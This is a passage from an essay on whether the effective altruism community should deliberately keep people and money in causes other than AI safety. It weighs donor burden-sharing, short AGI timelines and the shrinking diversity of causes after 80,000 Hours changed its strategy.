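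Donors can share the burden more evenly than workers can, because money is easy to divide. 80,000 Hours recommends that each interested donor cover part of a funding gap in proportion to their yearly giving, up to half of the charity's budget. The community could use the same rule to pay for salaries and retraining in other causes. Nora might take the malaria job because of her training, while people who stay in AI help fund the programme.

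### The case against a deliberate hedge

The community may not need to arrange any of this. Its members already disagree about causes, and most of them probably don't work on AI. When 80,000 Hours changed its strategy, a representative of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the wider community, said the centre would keep promoting the movement's principles rather than a single cause. An 80,000 Hours staff member guessed that it was good for the community to keep supporting other work. If disagreement already keeps enough people in other causes, asking more people to leave AI would make the mix worse.

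This case is stronger in an emergency. Someone who spends 2027 outside AI safety loses half the remaining time if AGI arrives at the end of 2028, but only about a twentieth if it arrives at the end of 2045. Another staff member wanted the community's organisations to act on their beliefs and make sure they weren't "missing the biggest thing currently happening". If the forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 are right, the experienced people who could help most don't have time to spread their efforts.

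But the natural hedge, disagreement about causes, may be shrinking. MacAskill reports that AI safety groups are often displacing effective altruism groups on university campuses. One commenter on 80,000 Hours' announcement cited survey results in which about 30% of members said they wouldn't have got involved if the movement hadn't focused on their top cause. If newcomers hear only about AI, fewer people who prefer other causes will join, and the community will eventually have to ask committed AI specialists to fill jobs in those causes. Disagreement about causes also doesn't protect the community when the funding for all of them depends on the same shares.

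The emergency argument is strongest for experienced people who can help immediately, and weaker for students who couldn't contribute before 2029. It gives almost no reason not to publish conditions for changing course, which 80,000 Hours' staff could probably draft in a week.
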